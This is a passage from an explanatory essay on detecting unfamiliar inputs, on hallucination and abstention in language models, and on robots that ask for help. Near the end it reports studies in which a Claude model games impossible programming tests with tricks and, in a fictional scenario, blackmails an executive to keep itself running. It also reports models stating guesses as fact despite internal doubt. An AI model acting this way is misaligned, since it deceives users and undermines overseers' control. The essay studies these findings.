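The same paper criticises detectors that use classifiers. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the network gave cats and dogs very similar features.

To estimate how much of this failure any detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a simple program on a network's features to tell familiar examples from unfamiliar ones. It learned from examples of both, an advantage real detectors don't have. It still made mistakes on a difficult set of unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, even with features from a very large model trained on internet pictures. Detection using Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average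 when the researchers kept only the most useful features, but those features differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another.

Scores based on a classifier's output do not separate uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty about whether any label applies. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. The network splits its probability among them, even though the picture is familiar. Detectors that use these scores also did no better than chance at identifying close-ups of striped patterns as unfamiliar, because the network's confidence was as high for them as for ordinary photographs.

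One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did less well with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to train a network to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of unrelated pictures. This improved detection in most of their tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should still classify correctly. If a clinic gets a new camera, for example, it is usually better for the classifier to keep working than to flag every photograph.

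I would not take all this to mean that current detectors are useless.

A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be right most of the time, as the far results show. The argument applies most strongly to a network's last layers, which training shapes to separate the known classes. On videos of surgery, PRISM, which also uses earlier layers, had an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 32.9% for the energy score. The network evidently contained information that its final scores did not reflect. But videos from another source may also differ in cameras and lighting, so PRISM may partly be detecting these differences.

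### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any algorithm trained only on familiar examples could be guaranteed to succeed. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible average loss in every situation under consideration. Each situation pairs a distribution of familiar inputs with one of unfamiliar inputs.

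Learning to detect unfamiliar situations reliably from familiar examples alone is provably impossible if the situations include every conceivable one. The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose a detector is trained on photographs of ten medical conditions, and 30% of the photographs of an eleventh are indistinguishable from 30% of the photographs of the first ten. If patients with the eleventh condition are rare, the detector makes fewer mistakes by treating these photographs as familiar. If they are common, it makes fewer by flagging them. The training data contain only familiar patients, so they can't show which choice is better.

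Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't show exactly where the familiar region ends. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures of the small size that Nalisnick and colleagues used, so the theorem doesn't imply that a realistic number of photographs would be enough to train a detector.

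Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the better benchmark results on such images. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they prove similar results for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

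*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, showing that detection becomes learnable if there is a gap of known size between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It also disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough, even under a weaker definition of learning.

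Suppose an engineer knows that every unfamiliar spot differs from every familiar one by more than 2 mm in diameter. The detector can then accept any spot whose diameter is within 2 mm of a training example's and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar spot, and it will flag fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. But the engineer can't learn the size of the gap from the training photographs, and if the eleventh condition produces spots of ordinary size, her assumption is false.

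### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4995} \approx 1.9\%$$

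This detector is much better than any in the benchmark table. At SCALE's average false-alarm rate on near images, 59.8%, only about 1 alarm in 630 would be right. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input, as if they were equally common. Some test data are even less realistic. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports that anomalies fill more than half of some test recordings of measurements taken over time, while in most real settings the chance of an anomaly is barely above zero.

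Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. In the earlier clinic, where a referral was a tenth as bad as an error, catching a patient with the eleventh condition was worth nearly 13 false alarms. The detector here produces about 53 for each catch, so the clinic would be better off without it. The detector might still be worthwhile if an alarm only prompted the nurse to take a second photograph.

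A second check can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent. If the clinic acts only when both raise an alarm, it catches about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar patients and has about 250 false alarms, so roughly 27% of its alarms are correct. Two scores from the same network would probably help much less, since one misleading feature could cause errors in both.

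### When the inputs look the same

Every score described so far depends only on the input, so none can detect pure concept shift. The same pictures get the same scores, and the detector flags them as often as before. A larger network, an ensemble or more unlabelled photographs wouldn't help, because the photographs haven't changed. Fang and colleagues define an unfamiliar input as one whose correct label is missing from the list, so their theorems don't cover this problem.

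To detect concept shift, a system needs feedback about the right answers. Suppose the classifier used to be wrong on 10% of patients and is wrong on 30% after the change. Among 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses, it would have made 2 errors on average before the change and would make 6 after it. If the error rate were still 10%, 6 or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time, so 6 errors would be good evidence of a change even in this small sample. Man and colleagues' homeostatic network relied on such feedback too.

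Feedback takes time, though, and may miss important cases. If only one patient in ten has a biopsy, the clinic will see about 200 patients before it has 20 results. And if doctors biopsy only the spots the classifier labels suspicious, they will get no feedback on the spots it labels harmless. If a change made some of those spots dangerous, the clinic might not notice until the patients became ill.

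Checking the inputs and the errors together helps identify what has changed. If the pictures look different but the error rate stays the same, the difference probably comes from a new camera or a new group of patients that the classifier can handle. If the error rate rises while the pictures look the same, the cause may be concept shift, or an eleventh condition that the detector can't distinguish from a mole. A doctor would have to examine the mistakes to find out which.

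### Whether the same limits apply to organisms

These limits don't depend on what a detector is made of. An animal that had learned only from familiar experiences, and then received only sensory input, would face the same problem of overlap. It also couldn't detect pure concept shift, because a feeling that depends only on sensory input can't change unless the input does. For example, mussels can become poisonous after an algal bloom without looking, smelling or tasting any different, so any unease based on those senses would be the same before and after the bloom.

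Animals usually start with more information. Natural selection has in effect tuned their alarms on dangers that killed other animals, much as an engineer can tune a detector on examples of unfamiliar images. These alarms rely on built-in assumptions, such as that bad air contains a lot of carbon dioxide, and fail when the assumptions are false, as with carbon monoxide. Fang and colleagues' work suggests that any successful alarm must rely on some assumptions. Evolution may have found better ones than engineers have, but that would be a difference in quality rather than in kind.

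Animals also cope with low base rates because many of their responses take little effort. If a bird takes off at every rustle in the grass and only 1.9% of the rustles come from a cat, it makes about 52 needless short flights for each one that might save its life. That is probably worthwhile for the bird, but a clinic might not accept the same ratio of needless examinations to useful ones.

A body's clearest advantage is the feedback it supplies. If the diner who ate the spoiled shellfish survives, she learns that food which seemed normal was bad, and nobody has to confirm a diagnosis or send her the result. A skin classifier can use the same kind of feedback, but only if the clinic collects it and passes it on.

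## Whether language models register what they do not know

An engineer can check whether a new skin photograph resembles the ones a classifier learned from, but it is harder to say what the same check would mean for a large language model. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Most questions that users type are new sequences of words, though the individual words are nearly always familiar.

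### Familiar words and unreliable answers

People sometimes ask a language model about a person or thing it learned nothing about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

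Other questions are impossible for anyone to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use the example of an owner whose dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. A model could know everything about prednisone and still be unable to answer, so more training data would not remove this uncertainty.

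A task can also be beyond a model's ability even when it involves nothing obscure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it harder for them to count individual letters.

Some answers also go out of date. If a country has elected a new president since a model's training data ended, the question "Who is the president?" looks the same but has a different answer, which is a case of concept shift. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on one set of questions whose answers had changed, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at abstaining.

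A detector that scores how unusual a text is might catch the obscure name, but it would probably miss the dog, the Ds and the president. It might also flag a badly misspelled question that the model can answer. A useful detector for a language model has to track whether the model can answer the question, which has little to do with how unusual the question looks.

### Features for known and unknown names

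Some models have an internal signal of this kind for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). A language model produces long lists of numbers at each step as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to a topic or property of the text.

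Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from an online database and tested what two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, could recall about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They then compared each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature with the highest, to avoid picking one that worked only for films, for example.

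The chosen feature was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A second feature was active for the real versions. Features for unknown names were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-name feature to the model's internal activity, it declined to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

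These additions were about twice the size of all the model's normal activity at that point, so they don't show what the feature does at its usual strength. In a more informative test, the researchers altered the model so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply. The model therefore seems to rely on this feature when it declines to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature made these components attend less even to known names.

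But when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it favored "yes" even for unknown names. A model can therefore have a signal that affects its refusals and still report inaccurately what it knows.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism that works in the opposite direction. Its "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When researchers turned up the "known answer" features for this question, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down for a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical".

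These tests used individual questions, so they don't give a success rate. They also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and turning up the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism is probably real but incomplete.

It also failed when the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer. The signal had responded to the familiar name rather than to whether the model could recall one of his papers. A classifier can similarly fail to flag an eleventh skin condition as unfamiliar if it looks like a mole.

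Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more relevant signal by searching a Gemma chat model for features whose activity just before an answer differed between right and wrong answers. They excluded questions the model declined to answer. The best feature distinguished wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 73.2%, which is useful but far from reliable. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature may represent the general idea of something being unknown, which the model can also apply to its own answers.

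More recent work suggests that such signals can be used much more effectively in some models than in others. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an intervention on ten open models, meant to make them commit to an answer less often when they should abstain. As the strength of the intervention rose from 1 to 3, the rate of false commitments fell from 38.0% to 14.7% in one Qwen model, but only from 43.3% to 40.9% in a Gemma model of similar size. At a strength of 1,000, most of the models were back close to their original rates. An engineer would therefore have to find the right setting for each model.

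### Asking the same question ten times

A program can also detect when a model may lack an answer by using only the model's outputs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a model that lacks an answer often gives different responses on different attempts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the method: a program samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

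Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a minor Flemish painter was born, and the correct answer is Ghent. The model words every answer differently ("Ghent", "He was born in Ghent", "The painter came from Ghent, in Flanders"). A program that compared only the wording would count ten different answers, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, whether or not they agreed. Grouping by meaning separates the cases:

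| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | What an alarm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ghent 10 times | 0 bits | stay silent, correctly |
| Ghent 5 times, Bruges 3 times, Antwerp twice | 1.49 bits | go off |
| Antwerp 10 times | 0 bits | stay silent, wrongly |

The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. An entropy check would therefore have flagged them, even though each date alone looked like something the model knew.

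According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently beat confidence measures based on the probabilities of individual words. It also works on different models without retraining them.

The last row of the table shows a kind of error this method misses. If a popular website gives the wrong birthplace and other sites copy it, a model may learn the error as firmly as it would learn a fact. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes these as answers that can be incompatible from one sample to the next. An error that the model repeats consistently fits neither description. Ensembles also miss an error that all their members learned.

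DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds falls in between. Ten answers divided between 2 and 3 have an entropy of at most 1 bit, or 0.47 bits if nine of the ten are the same. The question about the dog could escape detection, because a model that always assumed the dog weighed 10 kg would always recommend 50 mg, with an entropy of zero.

The method can also raise false alarms. A model asked ten times to name a Belgian city might name six different cities, all of them correct. High entropy indicates ignorance only when a question has a single right answer.

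### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Even if a model has a signal that it can't answer a question, the signal may not change what it tells the user. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Each of these had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion, might have an outdated answer, left out essential facts or did not make clear what the user wanted. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or said "I don't know".

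How often models abstained on these questions ranged from almost always, on a set of questions with unknown answers, to almost never, on a set of medical questions. Size hardly helped, as versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning models had been trained to answer. In one test, the researchers deleted everything from a mathematics problem except the final question. The models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

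The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally understand whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. The models sometimes do one of an alarm's three jobs, detecting the problem, but fail to do another, interrupting the response.

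However, doubt in a model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer. One of the two models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it would also express doubt about questions it could answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were unwarranted.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that described when the model should abstain. Models then abstained more often, without a large increase in the share of unwarranted abstentions. The researchers think such an instruction is unlikely to fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But if the models had declined more questions at random, they would also have declined more answerable ones. The result suggests that the models could already tell some answerable questions from ones they should decline, but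 weren't using the distinction.

These scores can't be used to judge current models, because the models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers have since replaced with much stronger systems. A small language model did the grading, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had also graded. The incentives that may have produced the scores are a better guide to whether the problem will last.

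### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins as an ordinary statistical error. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language, so it has to have learned the date from its training text. They show that, after pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

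If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species in her notebook only once, she has probably missed many others. Similarly, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, but the model has still learned to write sentences that contain birthdays.

This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it always answers "I don't know". Their result applies to models that reproduce the patterns of their training text well, which is the goal of pretraining. Post-training could teach a model to decline questions about birthdays it hasn't learned.

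They think post-training often fails to do so because of how researchers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining never earns one.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gives its users 4 right answers and 36 false ones. If only correct answers count, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. It would lose by 28 to 60 if a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

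Chow's rule also applies here, with exam marks in place of medical consequences. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a model scores best by always guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and no answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

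Their argument explains why a developer who competes on benchmark scores would end up with a model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing comes from this competition. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from Tülu, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of post-training. The first two stages generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing facts. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This fits the argument, but the last stage also changed what the model practised, so the reward may not be the only cause.

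Better benchmarks might not be enough either. Many developers train models on ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained this way can learn to sound sure even if no benchmark rewards it for guessing.

A calibrated model would also face these pressures. It could assign a probability of 30% to its best guess, be right 30% of the time, and still state the guess as fact, because stating it earns more points than declining.

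### Noticing a planted idea

If a model could report on its own internal states, a user could ask it whether it was unsure. But a model has learned from human descriptions of doubt and can produce a convincing one without any matching inner state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by creating the inner state himself. He finds the pattern of activity that represents a concept, adds it to the model's activity while the model is working on something else, and asks whether it notices anything. Because he knows what he added, he can check the answer.

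Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, noticed the added concept and named it correctly on about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. Less advanced models did much worse.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, compare this ability to a person's report that "something feels off". In their experiments, models detected a moderate share of the added concepts and gave no false alarms when nothing had been added. If that held up in larger tests, users could trust an alarm even when real anomalies were rare, which they can't do with most out-of-distribution detectors. But a clinic relying on such an alarm would still get no warning of many anomalies.

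Lindsey told Transformer that the ability to detect added concepts had emerged without training. Macar and colleagues found that it was strongest when a model acted as the assistant that post-training had produced, and they attribute it mainly to post-training. Both accounts can be right if developers never trained the models to detect added concepts but general training as an assistant brought it out.

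A conference abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds that the models can detect more than they normally report. Removing the internal patterns involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a specially trained pattern improved it by about 75%. Post-training again seems to affect how much of a signal reaches the answer.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim that language models have no internal monitoring, but they provide much less evidence about whether models recognize unfamiliar questions. Adding a concept to a model's activity creates a state that nothing in the conversation explains, whereas a question about a stranger's birthday may produce entirely normal activity, because models process questions about strangers all the time. A model could therefore become excellent at detecting added concepts and still make up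 the birthday.

### Surprise and desperation in a language model

Language models also have internal representations of emotions, which might work as alarms. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the relevant stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which gave a list of numbers called an emotion vector. They could then measure how strongly each vector was present in the model's activity when it processed other texts.

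The vectors have a structure like that of human emotions. The main dimension along which they vary correlates with how pleasant people rate each emotion (0.81), and another correlates with how arousing people rate it (0.66).

But a representation of valence and arousal is not the same as a state that is good or bad for the model. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in a text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or someone in a story. In one test, activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply on an email in which an executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of a person with the emotion, and say these do not imply any subjective experience. They did not find a lasting emotional state in the assistant, although the model can retrieve emotions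 represented earlier in the conversation.

The "surprised" vector looks most like a signal of unfamiliarity. In one conversation, a user asked the model to review a contract but did not attach it. The vector was barely active on the user's message and rose steeply as the model reasoned that there was no file. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest it might respond generally when assumptions turn out to be false.

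The researchers chose this single conversation from among those where the vector was most active. Its activity was highest on words such as "I don't see", when the model was already stating the problem, so the vector may reflect detection by another part of the model. The researchers did not remove or add surprise in this example to test whether the model would still notice the missing contract, and one conversation can't show how often surprise would accompany a wrong answer about a birthday.

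Fear is no clearer as a signal of uncertainty. The "terrified" vector became more active when a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg. That response was appropriate, but overdose is a well-documented danger that the model evidently recognised, so the vector, like a somatic marker, was responding to something the model had learned about.

The evidence that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour is much better. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a long list of numbers in less time than the computer needs. In one transcript, the vector rose as the attempts failed and fell once the model found a trick that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The model used such tricks about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when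 they increased it. A "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with the rate falling from about 65% to about 10%.

These changes were at most a tenth of the typical size of the model's activity, while Ferrando and colleagues used additions about twice the typical size of Gemma's activity to make it decline questions. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the emotion vectors evidently can have an effect without a very large change.

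Like an alarm, the "desperate" vector responds to repeated failure and changes what the model does next. But it made the model more likely to cheat on an impossible test, when the model should have stopped and told the user that the test was impossible. The vector also rose when the model was running short of its text allowance on an ordinary job, so it seems to track pressure more than unfamiliarity.

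A "nervous" vector may do more to restrain the model. In a fictional scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 could use an executive's affair to blackmail him into keeping it running. Suppressing the vector made the model blackmail him more often and express fewer moral reservations. The experiment tested a decision to do harm, and the model had read the relevant facts in emails, so the result doesn't show whether nervousness might also make a model hesitate before answering a question when it doesn't know the answer.

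An emotion vector can also affect a model without showing in what it writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the desperation vector in one of the programming tasks, the model cheated every time, up from 30% normally. Yet in the example they give, its reasoning was composed and methodical, with no clear sign of desperation.

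## Whether an alarm needs stakes to change behaviour

A language model can register doubt and still give a definite answer. Some researchers would say this is because the model has nothing to lose. Iacoboni's point about overconfident errors is an example, and in the UCLA Health release he adds that a system without internal costs also has no intrinsic reason to resist manipulation or behave consistently. Solms and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't "give a damn". They say their simulated agent moves closer to its own end if it is wrong about how to meet its needs, whereas a language model's false answer has "no consequence for its survival".

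"Stakes" can mean three things here. They can be penalties in training, as when a developer deducts points for wrong answers. They can be losses the system suffers from its errors while it is in use, as a hungry animal loses energy by taking a wrong turn. Or they can be felt, so that being wrong is unpleasant for the system. Iacoboni seems to mean losses in use, since he suggests giving AI systems "vulnerabilities". Solms and colleagues want losses in use too, and they expect their agent to feel them.

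A smoke alarm has no stakes in any of these senses, but it still wakes people because its maker connected a sensor to a siren. The argument is more plausible for a system that is pursuing a goal and has to let the alarm override that goal. Robots that ask for help are a good test of this.

### Robots that stop and ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot plans with a language model, which may confidently choose the metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a program that can make the robot ask first.

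The language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold, which Ren and colleagues set by conformal prediction on 400 example scenarios. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If options for both bowls remain, it asks the person which one they mean.

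Ren and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew, and on a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with never asking for help and with a simpler rule that used the same kind of probabilities without calibrating them. They adjusted the simpler rule until its plans were as good as KnowNo's, so that the two would differ mainly in how often they asked for help.

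| Task | Rule for asking | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | Never ask | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food | Uncalibrated rule | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 74% | 58% |
| Office kitchen | Never ask | 51% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | Uncalibrated rule | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |

The language model had no special training in when to ask, and it lost nothing when it was wrong, yet comparing its probabilities with a threshold was enough to interrupt the robot. So an alarm can stop a robot without any penalty for errors during use. Unless this robot felt something, an alarm also doesn't need a subject to whom errors matter. This alarm did need information about errors, so someone had to spend about four hours labelling the right answers in the 400 sorting examples.

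But these tests mostly involved vague instructions. The robot's planner had information about bowls and microwaves and lacked only which bowl the person meant, much as a language model can't give a dose without the dog's weight. KnowNo's guarantee also covers only scenarios like the 400 examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the assumption behind conformal prediction is less plausible when a system acts in a sequence of steps. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest score given to a correct step in each one.

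KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot generates several possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the outcome of each. A vision-language model then picks the outcome that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If several outcomes fit, the robot asks a question, such as whether the block should go on the left or the right. If none fits, it asks a person to correct its movements and then trains on the corrections. In ambiguous scenarios, this method did 30% better than earlier ones without calibration.

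Yuan and colleagues' robot does all three jobs of an alarm, including choosing what to do next, even though it has nothing at stake.

Other robots look up an expert's demonstrations of similar situations at each step. A robot can find the right demonstration and still move the bowl the wrong way. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network to predict how far the robot's planned action is from the expert's. For an action made up of $D$ numbers, that distance is

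$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\hat{a}_d - a_d}{\sigma_d}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{a}_d$ is the robot's number, $a_d$ is the expert's, and $\sigma_d$ is how much that number usually varies. Suppose an action has two numbers. If the robot is 4 cm off on one that usually varies by 2 cm and exactly right on the other, $u$ is 1.41. When the predicted distance is above a threshold, the expert takes over for that step.

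During training, Liu and colleagues sometimes gave the robot irrelevant demonstrations on purpose. They trained the network to give a high uncertainty score only if these demonstrations made the robot's action wrong. This fits well with defining an unfamiliar situation as one where the usual response has become unreliable.

The team chooses the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures. Suppose a user will accept a 10% failure rate, and the team tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each. A threshold with a true failure rate of 10% would produce three or fewer failures only about 0.8% of the time. If the team wants at most a 10% chance of approving any bad threshold, it can approve only those with three or fewer failures. It then picks the approved threshold that leads to the fewest requests.

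With three robot models on four sets of simulated tasks, average success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than with a method that looks up demonstrations but never asks for help. Some of that gain was inevitable because an expert did part of the work.

### Learning when a mistake can't be undone

An animal can learn from a loss only if it survives it. This weakens a possible argument for stakes, that an animal with something to lose can learn for itself what to avoid, while these robots only follow rules that engineers wrote. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it's too late to change.

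Their learner asks a mentor instead. Whenever it asks because a situation is unfamiliar, it stores the situation and the mentor's action. In a new situation, it works out what it would do and looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor did the same thing. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor.

This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's action there, Plaut and colleagues assume that

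$$|\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))| \leq L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Suppose the only measurement is the size of a spot, and $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre. If a patient has a 3.5 mm spot, following the advice for a 3 mm spot changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

The learner's average shortfall in reward, compared with the mentor, provably goes to zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already set the second of these goals for learners of this kind. The learner never observes its rewards, so it gets no signal that anything has gone well or badly for it. It does revise its predictions when they differ from the mentor's actions, so its errors have consequences only in the sense that they do in training.

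The learner may have to ask for help very often. With $n$ measurements and $T$ steps, the bound on the share of steps on which it asks shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound with one measurement is 10% over 10,000 steps and about 3% over a million. With ten measurements, it is about 66% and 53%, and a photograph contains thousands of measurements. The learner must also judge distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

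They also mention a kind of caution that their model leaves out. Someone who gets serious but nonfatal food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, because her body gave her feedback that the model's learner can get only from its mentor.

### Alarms that go off too late

In practice, the hard part has been deciding when to ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right.

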